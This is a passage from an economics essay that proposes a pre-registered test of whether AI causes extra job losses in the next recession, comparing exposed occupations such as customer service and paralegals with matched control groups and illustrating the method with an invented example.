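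But employers may also keep people because they would be hard to replace. With the labour force barely growing, a manager who dismisses a clerk this year may not find another next year. A recession would remove that worry, because plenty of people would be looking for work. The manager might then dismiss the clerk even if the AI had not improved.

Hiring can help distinguish these motives. Employers who need the work done should replace people who leave, while those who only want to avoid the cost and unpleasantness of layoffs should let the team shrink. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hiring is weak, but job openings have risen over the past year, which suggests that many employers want more staff than they have. Low layoffs therefore count strongly against the idea that firms are full of people whom AI has already made unnecessary. They are less useful for predicting what will happen in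 the next recession, when firms may cut jobs for smaller savings.

### A test for the next recession

A fair test needs a list of occupations chosen before the recession starts. Otherwise an economist can wait to see which jobs disappear and then explain why AI took them. Acemoglu considers customer service and back-office work most vulnerable for now, and estimates that they employ 8 or 9 million Americans. But including some of these jobs would make the test misleading. Bookkeepers, data entry clerks and bank tellers are among the occupations that earlier technology hit hardest, so employment in these jobs would probably not recover after the next recession even without AI.

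Jobs that recovered after both the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, but in which AI now does much of the work, are better candidates. Customer service representatives, accountants and paralegals may qualify, depending on what the employment records show. Each needs a comparison group with similar pay and sensitivity to recessions. In insurance, for example, people who process claims on a computer could be compared with adjusters who inspect damaged houses.

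The 2001 and 2008–09 recessions show how such groups fared before generative AI existed. The 2020 recession is a poor comparison, because lockdowns favoured work that people could do from home. The measure is:

Extra loss = gap between exposed and comparison jobs after the next recession − average gap after 2001 and 2008–09

The best time to measure it is two years after output regains its previous peak, because by then employers who had cut staff only for lack of sales should have hired again. Here is an invented example, with changes in employment since just before each recession:

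| | Exposed jobs | Comparison jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after 2001 and 2008–09 | −1% | −2% | +1 point |
| After the next recession | −11% | −3% | −8 points |
| Extra loss | | | 9 points |

Briggs's figure of 4% per point suggests that a three-point rise in unemployment would bring an extra loss of 12%. He chose occupations that technology had hit especially hard, so a reasonable minimum for AI is about half that, or 6%. In a group of 8.5 million workers, this would be about 500,000 jobs, which the household survey could probably detect if researchers averaged a year of data. An extra loss of less than 2% would count against the argument. So would a deep fall that reversed once sales recovered, because that happens in ordinary recessions.

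The test should also cover the years before the recession. If employment in exposed jobs falls relative to other jobs at the same pace in good years and bad, AI may be replacing workers, but firms aren't waiting for a recession to do it.

The cause of the recession could distort the test. If AI investment collapsed, technology companies would dismiss programmers whether or not AI could do their work, much as they did after the dot-com bust. Researchers should therefore exclude technology companies and check whether the extra job losses are larger at firms that used AI heavily before the recession. Layoff announcements are a poor substitute. Human Resources Director reports that employers cited AI in 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21% of the total, but in a recession they would have even more reason to blame technology for their own mistakes.

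The next recession may be years away. In Graetz and Michaels's sample of rich countries, about one year in six was a recession year. But the argument applies to any firm whose sales fall, and sales can fall in one industry while the rest of the economy grows. If the argument is right, when mortgage lending slumps, lenders that use AI will cut more loan processors than those that don't, and hire fewer back when lending recovers. If several such slumps pass and the AI users rehire just as many people, there will be much less reason to expect a wave of AI job losses in the next national recession.
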